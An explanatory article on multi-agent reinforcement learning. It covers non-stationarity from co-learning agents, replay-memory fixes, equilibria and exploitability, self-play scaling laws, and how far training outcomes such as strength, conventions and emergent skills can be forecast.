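# Predicting what agents learn when they train on data they generate together

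## How agents that learn together make their own training data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, so that it collects more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together in one environment, each with its own reward or all with a shared one. Typical applications are board games and video games, fleets of warehouse robots, autonomous driving and automated trading.

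An agent in such a system learns from its experience, which depends on the actions of other agents that are also learning. The agents' own current or past policies produce the training data, so the character of the data shifts whenever one of those policies changes. Predicting what a training run will produce has to start from this loop between policies and data.

### The Markov game

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, a model that Shapley introduced in 1953. In the definition that Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use, it consists of

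- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a set of states $s$, each a complete description of the environment at one moment, and a rule for drawing the first one;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one choice $a_i$ from every agent makes up a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$;
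- one reward function $R_i$ per agent, which depends on the state and on the joint action.

At each step, all agents choose their actions at the same time, the environment moves to its next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Training aims to raise an agent's expected return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. A game is zero-sum if the agents' rewards always sum to zero. It is common-reward if all agents receive the same reward, and general-sum in all other cases.

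Albrecht and colleagues use a small foraging task as their running example. Two agents walk around an 11 by 11 grid with two items on it. Either agent can pick up the first item alone. They can pick up the second only if both stand next to it and choose "collect" in the same step, and each then receives a reward of 1/3.

### The rules as one agent experiences them

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. What does that environment look like from the inside? Agent $i$ controls only $a_i$. The others draw their actions from their policies $\pi_j$, so the transition rule that agent $i$ actually faces is an average over what they might do:

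$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of every agent except $i$. The effective reward is the same kind of average. $T$ is fixed, but the formula also depends on the policies $\pi_j$, which change as the agents learn.

Early in training, when the two foragers are next to the shared item, the partner picks at random among its six actions, so it chooses "collect" with probability 1/6. For the first agent, "collect" then works about 17% of the time and is worth about 0.06 in immediate reward. If the partner later learns to collect 95% of the time, the same action in the same state works 95% of the time and is worth about 0.32, even though the rules of the game haven't changed. When other agents' learning changes an agent's effective environment in this way, researchers call it non-stationarity.

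*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) proves that if the other agents' policies stay fixed during an episode (one play-through from start to finish), the averaged problem gives an agent exactly the same distribution of experience and the same expected return as the full game. The agent therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem in each episode, but that problem changes slightly between episodes as the other agents learn, even if the agent itself does not.

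How different the next problem can be depends on how far the other policies move. Malenfant measures this movement by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the old and new policies give to any set of actions. With one partner, the distribution over whole episodes shifts by at most the number of transitions in an episode times the partner's total variation distance at the state where it is largest. If an episode has 50 transitions and the partner's policy moves by 0.002 per update, this worst-case bound grows by 0.1 per update. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so after ten updates the bound no longer limits the shift. Under smooth updates, halving the partners' learning rate doubles the time before this happens.

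### Fixed data, an agent's own data, and data that others help to make

In supervised learning, which is used to train image classifiers, a developer collects the dataset before training begins. The developer can then count what is in it and remove unwanted examples. During training, the dataset stays fixed while the model's parameters change.

A single reinforcement learner has no such dataset. It produces its own, and the probability of any particular sequence of states and actions is

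$$\Pr(s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots) = \mu(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

with $\mu$ the rule for the first state. As the policy $\pi$ changes, the agent visits different places. A robot that has learned to avoid the stairs will record little about stairs. But $T$ stays as it was, so each old record remains true: if the robot once tipped over on the top step, it would tip over there again. Old data can be unrepresentative without being false.

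With several learners, the product gains a factor $\pi_j(a_{j,t} \mid s_t)$ for every other agent. If agent $i$ stores only its own side of events (state, own action, reward, next state), each record is a draw from $T_i$ as it was when the event occurred. The record itself may later be misleading, no matter how often the agent visits that state. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that past experience can represent future interactions only where transitions and rewards do not change over time.

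Albrecht and colleagues point out that single-agent learning is not quite stationary either. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action partly from their own estimates of what comes after it, and those estimates shift as the policy improves. When several agents learn together, the environment itself changes too.

An agent's expected return can rise or fall while its own policy and the game stay the same, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally. A falling training curve may therefore mean that the agent has got worse or that its opponents have got better, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

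### Matching pennies

The smallest game that shows the whole problem has one state and two players, who each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices match, and the opponent wins if they differ. In each cell, the matcher's payoff comes first.

| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Matcher plays tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

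If the opponent plays heads with probability $p$, heads is worth $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ to the matcher, and tails is worth $1 - 2p$. Against an opponent who plays heads 70% of the time, heads is worth +0.4, so the matcher learns to play heads. The opponent starts losing and learns to play heads only 30% of the time. Heads is then worth −0.4 to the matcher, and tails +0.4.

Suppose the matcher estimates values from a memory that holds equal parts of both periods. The average payoff in that memory is 0 for both heads and tails, which is wrong for both periods. These averages would be correct against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, but the matcher has never faced such an opponent.

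The larger the memory, the longer the error lasts. If a fraction $f$ of the records date from before the switch, the estimate for heads is $0.4f - 0.4(1-f) = 0.8f - 0.4$, which stays positive until half of the memory is new. A matcher that remembers the last 10,000 rounds and plays whatever looks best therefore keeps playing heads for about 5,000 rounds after the switch. In those rounds it loses 0.4 per round on average, while tails would have earned it 0.4.

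Part of the problem is that the matcher doesn't record the opponent's coin. Albrecht and colleagues note that in rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays rock once against scissors and once against paper may conclude that rock is worth 0, because its table has no column for the other player's move. If the matcher recorded both coins, its records would stay accurate, since heads against heads always pays +1. But to choose a coin, it would still need to know what the opponent is likely to play now, which keeps changing.

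### Stale replay memory

Deep Q-learning, a standard method that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, uses a memory like the 10,000-round one. It stores the agent's experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, which reduces the data needed and makes training more stable. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identified a problem with using this memory when agents learn independently. An agent without a memory can gradually track the others as they change, but an agent with one keeps training on how they used to behave. Albrecht and colleagues give an example from chess. One player wins early on with a weak opening, and the other learns to refute it. The old victories stay in the first player's memory, so training on them continues to favour the opening.

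The crude remedies are to shorten the memory or to drop it, and both waste data. Foerster and colleagues proposed two better ones. The first reweights each old record by how likely the other agents' actions are now, relative to how likely they were at the time. Matching pennies shows the correction at work. An old record in which the opponent played heads gets weight $0.3/0.7$, and one in which it played tails gets $0.7/0.3$. The corrected value of heads, computed from first-period data alone, is

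$$0.7 \cdot \tfrac{0.3}{0.7} \cdot (+1) + 0.3 \cdot \tfrac{0.7}{0.3} \cdot (-1) = 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4,$$

which is the right answer for the second period. The price is that someone must know every agent's policy at both times. A developer who trains all the agents does know them; an agent out in the world does not. The weights can also become enormous. If the opponent once took an action 1% of the time and now takes it half the time, a single old record counts fifty-fold, and the estimate swings with it. And where agents see only part of the state, the ratio is no longer exact.

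The second remedy attaches a "fingerprint" to each record, a small amount of information that shows how old the record is, so that the network can learn different values for different stages of training. In tests on small-scale combat in the video game StarCraft, Foerster and colleagues found that both methods let independent learners use a replay memory successfully.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorted the algorithms of the time by how they treat other learners: some ignore them, some forget old data, some prepare for a known class of opponents, some build a model of the opponent as they go, and the most elaborate assume that the opponent is also modelling them. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the methods that deep learning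 had added. A prominent one is the centralised critic, a network that sees all agents' observations and actions during training and scores each agent's choices; at run time the agents act without it. Papoudakis and colleagues wrote that each agent then perceives the environment as stationary. This is true of the next state and reward, which depend only on the joint action, but it is too strong for long-run value, which also depends on what the other agents do later, under policies that are still changing.

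### Why the single-agent convergence proof no longer applies

Q-learning, the method underneath deep Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it nudges the estimate towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

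The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. For a single agent with a finite table of states and actions, the estimates provably converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. The sum of the learning rates must be infinite, so that the estimates can move any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise averages out. The proof relies on the fact that, on average, each update pulls the whole table towards one fixed point, the true values $Q^*$.

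With other learners present there is no single fixed point. Foerster and colleagues write out the equation that the correct values must satisfy for agent $i$:

$$Q_i^*(s, a_i \mid \pi_{-i}) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) \left[ r + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \max_{a_i'} Q_i^*(s', a_i') \right]$$

The only part that changes over time is $\pi_{-i}$, the other agents' policies. Each time they learn, the updates pull towards a different point.

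The conditions on the learning rate do not help here, and they can make learning worse. The schedule $\alpha = 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ satisfies both, but in matching pennies it makes the estimate a plain average over every round so far. After 10,000 rounds against the 70% opponent, the matcher needs another 10,000 against the 30% opponent to bring its estimate down to 0. Small steps in the estimates also do not guarantee small steps in behaviour. An agent that plays whichever side of the coin has the higher estimate switches from almost always heads to almost always tails when the two estimates cross, and its opponent suddenly faces a very different game.

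The old theorem would apply again if the other agents' policies settled down, because agent $i$ would then eventually face a fixed environment. But whether they settle down depends on whether agent $i$'s policy does, so assuming that they do would make the proof circular. A convergence theorem has to cover all the learners at once. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the known ones cover only restricted kinds of games and mostly particular algorithms.

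Independent learners can still succeed without the guarantee. In the foraging task, Albrecht and colleagues averaged 50 training runs of independent Q-learning and found that it reached the optimal joint behaviour. It also learned faster than a single central learner controlling both agents, because each independent agent explores 6 actions per state while the central learner explores 36. Central learning avoids this kind of non-stationarity, but with five agents it would face 7,776 joint actions. Niedziółka-Domański (2026), in *A Case for Decentralized Model-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports the opposite result in a task where agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks. Independent deep Q-learners did not improve over 200,000 episodes with three agents, and failed over a million episodes with four.

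Niedziółka-Domański blames non-stationarity, but the same experiment gives a reason for caution. A second type of learner, which also trained without any shared information but first built a predictive model of its surroundings, did about as well as a standard method with a centralised critic. Those agents also changed as they learned, so each still faced a non-stationary environment. Non-stationarity therefore did not make the task unlearnable on its own, though it may have done so in combination with a particular algorithm. This was a small study of one environment, so it is unclear how far the result generalises.

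### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

Two terms from game theory help describe where the agents might settle, if they settle at all. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the highest possible expected return against given policies of the others. In matching pennies, the matcher's best response to an opponent who plays heads 70% of the time is to play heads every time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Matching pennies has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose by tossing a fair coin and expect to earn 0.

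When players learn independently, nothing in the matcher's data holds it at 50:50, because heads and tails are worth the same to it when its opponent plays 50:50. Papoudakis and colleagues describe a similar process in rock-paper-scissors, where one player comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, and the first then reacts to that. The players sometimes cycle like this endlessly.

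A policy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against it than against equilibrium play. A player who flips a fair coin has an exploitability of 0, one who shows heads 70% of the time has 0.4, and one who always shows heads has 1. To measure exploitability in a larger game, a developer freezes the policy and trains a fresh opponent against it. Because the frozen policy doesn't change, the opponent's environment is stationary and training it is single-agent learning. The trained opponent may miss the best response, in which case the policy is more exploitable than the measured value.

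Outside zero-sum games, a small gain from deviating can be poor evidence of a good outcome. Albrecht and colleagues construct a two-player game whose only Nash equilibrium pays each player 100. The game also has a pair of actions that pays each player 1, from which neither can gain more than 1 by switching alone. Agents playing that pair are close to equilibrium as measured by the incentive to deviate, but each earns 99 less than at the Nash equilibrium.

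In self-play, a single learner trains against or alongside current or past copies of itself. TD-Gammon, an early success in the 1990s, learned backgammon by playing only against its current self, and the dice rolls made its games varied. Later systems for games such as Go also draw opponents from stored earlier versions. The $\pi_j$ in the effective transition rule are then the agent's own policy or recent versions of it, so each improvement changes the problem the agent has to solve next. This sometimes leads to abilities that no one wrote into the reward. Some authors use the term more loosely for any set-up in which all agents run the same learning algorithm, so a claim that a method "converges in self-play" may mean only that it converges when every agent uses it.

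In all of these set-ups, the developer writes the reward functions, builds or picks the environment, and selects the learning algorithm, but the agents generate the data during training. Nobody can therefore inspect the data beforehand, as one would a supervised dataset. By the end of training, much of the data describes opponents and partners that no longer exist. The practical question is how much the developer's three choices already determine about the final policies.

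## Deciding what to predict: strength, strategy, convention or new ability

Whether a developer can predict a training run depends on which property of the trained agents they are forecasting. Two chess programs can be equally hard to beat and still favour different openings, so a forecast of their strength may be right while a forecast of their openings does no better than chance. Before anyone can judge a claim that a multi-agent system is or isn't predictable, someone has to name the property and say how to check the forecast. Most questions about a training run concern one of five properties.

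| Target | Example of a forecast | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strength | "Ten times the compute will add 500 rating points" | Gap between the predicted and the measured rating |
| Average payoff to the group | "The two foragers will earn 0.6 between them per episode, give or take 0.05" | Error in the mean, and the share of runs inside the stated range |
| Strategy or convention | "There is a 70% chance that the robots will learn to pass on the left" | The probability given to what actually happened |
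| Policy at a given moment | "After a million steps, the matcher will play heads half the time" | Total variation distance between the predicted and the actual policy |
| Abilities nobody listed | "There is a 10% chance of a useful skill that is not on our list" | Judges compare the trained agents with the list, over many runs |

The forecaster has to write the forecast down before the run and attach a range or probability to it. A forecast such as "the agents will learn to cooperate" is compatible with almost any result.

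### Strength: scaling laws for self-play

A player's results depend on the opponents, so researchers usually measure strength with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two players have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the first player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

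A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates performance to resources such as computation. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, fitted one for AlphaZero, a self-play algorithm from DeepMind in which a neural network suggests moves and a tree search improves on them. The game was Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, with compute limits that rose from $10^{12}$ operations on the smallest board to $10^{17}$ on the largest. With perfect play set at 0, the strongest agents between random and perfect play followed

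$$\text{Elo} \approx 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400$$

where $C$ is the number of operations used in training and $n$ is the length of the board's side. On a 9 by 9 board, $10^{15}$ operations give a rating of about −620, which means an expected score of 3% against a perfect player. With $10^{16}$ operations, the rating is about −110 and the expected score 35%.

Jones also found that a curve fitted only to small boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones, and that the error shrank exponentially as more boards were added to the fit. But the curve describes the best agent at each level of compute, across networks of many sizes. A developer who trains one network once could easily get a weaker agent than the curve predicts.

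Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, and repeated each run with six seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.) They used playing strength $\gamma$, which is related to the rating by $r = 400 \log_{10} \gamma$, and found for Connect Four that

$$\gamma \propto N^{0.88}, \qquad \gamma \propto C^{0.55}$$

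The first relation holds for networks with $N$ parameters and ample training, and the second holds for networks of the best size for their compute. In Pentago, the exponents were 0.87 and 0.55, respectively. The compute relation also held for averages over seeds, so it applies to typical runs as well as the best ones.

An exponent of 0.55 means 220 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, less than half of what Jones found in Hex. Doubling the compute gives an expected score of 59% against the old agent in Connect Four, and roughly two thirds in Hex. Neumann and Gros do not know why the slopes differ, but suggest the choice of game or the shape of the networks. Until someone finds out, a developer has to measure the slope for each new game before extrapolating. The measurement also has to come from matches, because the network's error on positions labelled by a perfect solver was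 a poor guide to strength.

### Where forecasts of strength fail

The curves necessarily flatten near perfect play. More surprisingly, ratings can also fall as networks grow. In the later paper *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained the same kind of agent on Checkers and on Oware, another game of capturing pieces. Ratings rose with network size at first, then fell once the networks passed a certain size. Perfect play did not cause the fall, since Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

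Their explanation is based on how often each position occurs. In Checkers and Oware, pieces leave the board until few arrangements remain, which means that many games pass through the same late positions. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up and the endings stay varied. The large Oware networks learned the common late positions better than small networks did, but were worse at the openings, which matter more. The largest network improved on early positions at first, then got worse at them towards the end of training.

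Neumann and Gros suspect the cause is non-stationarity, meaning that the value of an opening position shifts as both players learn, while the value of a nearly finished game stays much the same. This remains a hypothesis, because removing all the late turns from the training data did not fix the problem.

Elo ratings can also mislead about who will win, because they assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Jones's counterexample is rock-paper-scissors, where three agents that each always play a different move would all get the same rating. Equal ratings imply even odds in every match, although the winner of each match is certain.

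A smooth trend across large experiments also does not guarantee a narrow forecast for one run. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) reports ten training runs that differed only in seed. The agents learned the competitive game of that name by PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy in small steps. After 12,000 episodes, their win rates against a random player ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%. The two weakest were still improving, so the runs may have differed mainly in how fast they learned, but anyone deploying an agent after 12,000 episodes would still face this spread. The win rate during self-play only roughly predicted the win rate against the random player, with a correlation of 0.47.

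### Average payoff to the group

Forecasting a group's total payoff is useful when agents can do well or badly together, as in traffic or a market. In a zero-sum game the total is always zero, so the forecast is uninformative. Total payoff is often easier to forecast than behaviour. If two conventions lead to the same total, a forecaster can get it right without knowing which one the agents will adopt.

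The payoff can still be hard to predict when the learners keep reacting to one another. *AI-Farol* (2026) simulates a bar and its customers, who all learn. In one pairing, the customers used a no-regret method and the bar used Q-learning. (Regret is how much more a learner would have earned with the best single fixed action in hindsight, and a no-regret method drives average regret towards zero.) Mean attendance and profit were higher in longer runs, but so was the spread between seeds. The standard deviation as a fraction of the mean rose from 0.067 to 0.144 and then to 0.183. A forecaster would have needed a range almost three times as wide relative to the mean, even though the mean was improving. *AI-Farol* treats the growing spread as consistent with learners that never settle, but not as proof. Different seeds may instead have settled in different places.

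### Which strategy or convention

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that separately trained agents can prefer different strategies. It compares how networks from four training runs with different seeds play the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Black has two main replies at the third move, pushing a pawn to a6 or bringing a knight to f6 (the Berlin defence). After a million training steps, the four networks gave the replies these probabilities.

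| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Either of the two | 94.7% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

These are the probabilities the network gives to moves in a single position before the tree search, which may revise them, so they are not frequencies of moves in actual games. McGrath and colleagues note that in chess theory there is no major difference between the two replies. The four networks were plausibly about equally strong, since they shared an algorithm and a length of training, but that is an inference from the set-up, because the comparison uses move probabilities and involves no matches between the four.

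The bottom row shows how much the wording of a forecast matters. "The main reply will be a6 or the Berlin" was right in all four runs, but "The main reply will be the Berlin" was right in only two. A common score for such forecasts is $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave each reply 50% scores 1 bit per run. One who gave the Berlin 90% scores 0.15 bits in two runs and 3.3 in the other two, so their average of 1.7 is worse.

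Simpler learners can differ just as much. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran one configuration with 100 seeds and measured how strongly each agent's actions depended on what it observed. For the Q-learners, the result ranged from 0 bits, or no dependence, to 0.918 bits, close to the maximum. An agent with a fixed, hand-written rule also varied, from 0.004 to 1 bit, because the other agents produced the signal it responded to. With only five seeds, the results had seemed to split into two types. Small samples can also mislead when measuring stability.

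Which equilibrium agents reach can depend on the learning algorithm rather than on chance. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) studied small two-player zero-sum games with many equilibria, which all have the same value but involve different behaviour. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the algorithm R-NaD settled on bluffing 18.0% of the time, and CFR+ on 6.8%. R-NaD tends to reach the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly over the actions. It did so in all 162 randomly generated games in which both algorithms converged.

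A developer who knows this about R-NaD can forecast, within limits, which equilibrium it will reach. Leal's algorithms calculated exact values without sampling, so the random seed could not have affected the result. In deep reinforcement learning, sampling and random initial networks introduce randomness. The equilibrium also changed when Leal changed R-NaD's starting policy.

Sometimes a developer can remove the need to predict which convention agents will adopt. *DICE* (2026) analyses a coordination game with two stable conventions and an unstable mixture of them. The method rewards agents for acting randomly, and a temperature setting controls how strongly. Above a temperature of about 0.261, only one equilibrium remains, but the agents act more randomly than they otherwise would.

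A wrong forecast does more harm when it is about a convention than when it is about a chess opening. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the game's value whichever equilibrium the opponent plays. But a robot that passes on the left will collide with one that passes on the right, however well each works with partners from its own training run. Cross-play tests for this kind of mismatch by pairing agents from separate runs.

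### The policy at a given moment

Predicting an agent's policy at step one million is harder than predicting its long-run average policy. Suppose the matcher's probability of playing heads in matching pennies swings between 30% and 70%. A forecast of 50% heads matches the average policy exactly, but at either end of the swing it is off by 0.2 in total variation distance.

This gap matters because some algorithms output the average policy over training and others output the last one. In several of Leal's games, the last policy of an unregularised method (one without a term that pulls the policy towards a reference) kept cycling, and Leal reports that more iterations would not remove the cycles. In these cases, a developer who ships the last checkpoint can't rely on a theorem about the average policy.

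The rough order in which skills appear can be more repeatable. In AlphaZero's chess training, McGrath and colleagues found that the network learned the value of the pieces mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000. When they repeated the training, chess concepts developed very similarly. But they warn that the timing depends on the configuration, such as how often the program that generates the games receives the latest network. A developer who changes that setting therefore needs a new forecast.

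### Abilities that nobody listed

Forecasters cannot assign a probability to a new ability they haven't thought of, such as the hide-and-seek agents' use of boxes as barricades. They can forecast whether an ability outside a written list will appear, and perhaps how soon, but the score will then depend on how thoroughly the judges look for one.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal way to think about systems that keep producing surprises. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which could be the policies saved during training. An observer who has seen the artefacts up to time $t$ predicts the one at a later time $T$, and $\ell(t, T)$ is the error. The system is novel to this observer if

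$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

In words, whatever the observer has seen so far, a harder artefact to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

so that seeing more of the history always improves the prediction. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both. A television that shows random noise fails the first test, because an observer who has learned the noise distribution has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it fails the second, because old channels say nothing about the next one.

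The definition doesn't specify how large the error must be. A system would still count as novel if the error grew forever by ever smaller amounts and never exceeded 1%. An open-ended system can therefore still be predictable enough for practical purposes. The definition also covers an unlimited future, while real training runs end. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, whose novelty to human observers began to level off after about a month of training.

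### Prediction, explanation and the observer

Whether a system counts as novel and learnable also depends on who is observing it and what they try to predict. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle who knows equilibrium play in Go and predicts only AlphaZero's win rate against itself. No AlphaZero policy is novel to this observer. Expert players find the policies surprising and learn from them. An average player is surprised too, but eventually can't work out how to improve by studying the games, so the system stops being learnable for that player.

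The same applies to the scaling laws. Elo ratings in Hex self-play follow a smooth curve, but individual moves in the same runs could still be hard to predict.

Results that were not predicted can sometimes still be explained afterwards. The decline of large networks in Oware broke the earlier pattern, but Neumann and Gros could partly explain it once they had seen it. Their explanation suggests that similar problems may appear in other games where many matches lead to the same few endings. The split over the Ruy Lopez gives less basis for a forecast, because chess theory explains why both replies are good but not why a given seed led to one of them.

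Forecasts can also work without an explanation. Jones points out that the two-thirds rule in Hex matches a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Jones says the match may be a coincidence, but the rating curve predicts results either way.

These distinctions help in judging broader warnings. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that systems which adapt to one another can produce "dangerous feedback loops and unpredictability", and they list chaos among the possible causes. The warning is well founded for particular targets and observers, especially when agents from different owners meet and nobody knows all the policies. But co-adapting agents are not always fundamentally unpredictable, since Jones could forecast the strength of agents that learned entirely from one another.

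The choice of opening may be uncertain only to the observer. Someone who has the code, the seed and hardware that adds no randomness of its own can find out which reply a run will favour by carrying out the same run first. But that takes as much compute as the run itself, and a useful forecast has to take less.

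## Finding out which convergence guarantees apply

If someone has proved where a learning rule ends up in a certain kind of game, a developer can predict part of a training run's outcome without using any compute. But theorems are easy to misapply. For example, a result proved for two players may not hold for three. A careful lookup has four steps.

1. Classify the game by its rewards. It may be a two-player zero-sum game, a common-reward game, a potential game (where a single function tracks every agent's gain from switching actions) or a general game with mixed interests.
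2. Write down the learning rule as the code runs it, including the step size, what each agent observes and which policy the developer will keep.
3. Look up what theorists have proved for that game and that rule together.
4. State the forecast that follows, and say which property of the agents it concerns.

| Game | Learning rule | Proved result | What a developer can forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Both players have low regret | The average policies approach a Nash equilibrium | How exploitable the average policies are |
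| Two-player zero-sum | Regularised updates with small enough steps | The last policy settles at or near a Nash equilibrium | How the last policy behaves, if the updates are exact |
| Common-reward or potential | Agents take turns switching to better actions | The switching stops at a Nash equilibrium | That the agents settle, but not where |
| General | All agents have low regret | Average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium | How little a fixed action would have added, and sometimes a bound on total payoff |
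| General | Anything else | Usually nothing | Nothing without simulations or test runs |

The class of game depends on the rewards the developer actually gives. If each forager keeps what it collects, the foraging task has mixed interests. If both receive the total, it is a common-reward game. The number of players also matters, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if someone adds a player who does nothing and receives the negative of the other two's combined reward. A guarantee for three-player zero-sum games would therefore have to cover every two-player game, and the two-player zero-sum results don't imply such a guarantee.

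### Regret and the Hedge rule

Suppose a player chooses among $K$ actions for $T$ rounds. Let $u_t(a)$ be what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, given what the others did, and let $\pi_t$ be the player's policy in that round. The average regret is

$$R_T = \max_a \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a) \;-\; \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_a \pi_t(a)\,u_t(a)$$

Hedge, or multiplicative weights, is a rule that keeps regret low against any opponent. It plays each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta \cdot \text{total the action would have earned so far})$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

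The proof follows one quantity, $W_t = \sum_a \exp\big(\eta \sum_{s \le t} u_s(a)\big)$, which starts at $K$. At the end, $\ln W_T$ is at least $\eta$ times the best action's total. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, $\ln W_t$ also grows in each round by at most $\eta$ times the player's expected payoff plus $\eta^2/8$, by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. Combining the two gives

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}, \qquad\text{which is}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}} \quad\text{for}\quad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln K}{T}}$$

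With three actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, $\ln K$ is about 1.10, so reaching an average regret of at most 0.01 takes about 5,500 rounds with a step size of 0.04. Reaching 0.001 takes a hundred times as many rounds. Adding actions increases the number of rounds much less, and a player with 100 actions needs about 23,000 rounds to reach 0.01.

Hedge also requires the reward that every action would have earned in each round. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives only the reward of the action it took, so this bound doesn't apply to it directly.

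### From low regret to equilibrium in zero-sum games

Let $A$ be the payoff matrix of a two-player zero-sum game. The row player wants $x^\top A y$ to be large and the column player wants it small, where $x$ and $y$ are their policies. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages of their policies over $T$ rounds. Their average regrets are

$$R^{\text{row}} = \max_x x^\top A \bar y - \frac1T\sum_t x_t^\top A y_t, \qquad R^{\text{col}} = \frac1T\sum_t x_t^\top A y_t - \min_y \bar x^\top A y$$

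The average payoff appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels when they are added:

$$\max_x x^\top A \bar y - \min_y \bar x^\top A y = R^{\text{row}} + R^{\text{col}}$$

The left side is the combined gap, the total that the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's average policy. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If both players use Hedge for 5,500 rounds, each player's regret is at most 0.01, so the gap is at most 0.02 and neither average policy has an exploitability above 0.02. The terms cancel only because one player's gain is the other's loss.

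Papers report the gap on different scales. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines exploitability as half the gap, while *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) reports the whole gap. A score of 0.01 in the first paper would therefore be 0.02 in the second.

### Why the last policy can still be bad

Suppose two players of matching pennies repeat this four-round cycle.

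| Round | Matcher | Opponent | Matcher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | +1 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | +1 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | −1 |

Each player earns 0 over the cycle, and would also have earned 0 by always playing heads or always playing tails. Both therefore have zero regret, and their average policies are 50:50, the Nash equilibrium. But in every round, however long they train, each player chooses one side of the coin with certainty, so its policy has the maximum exploitability of 1.

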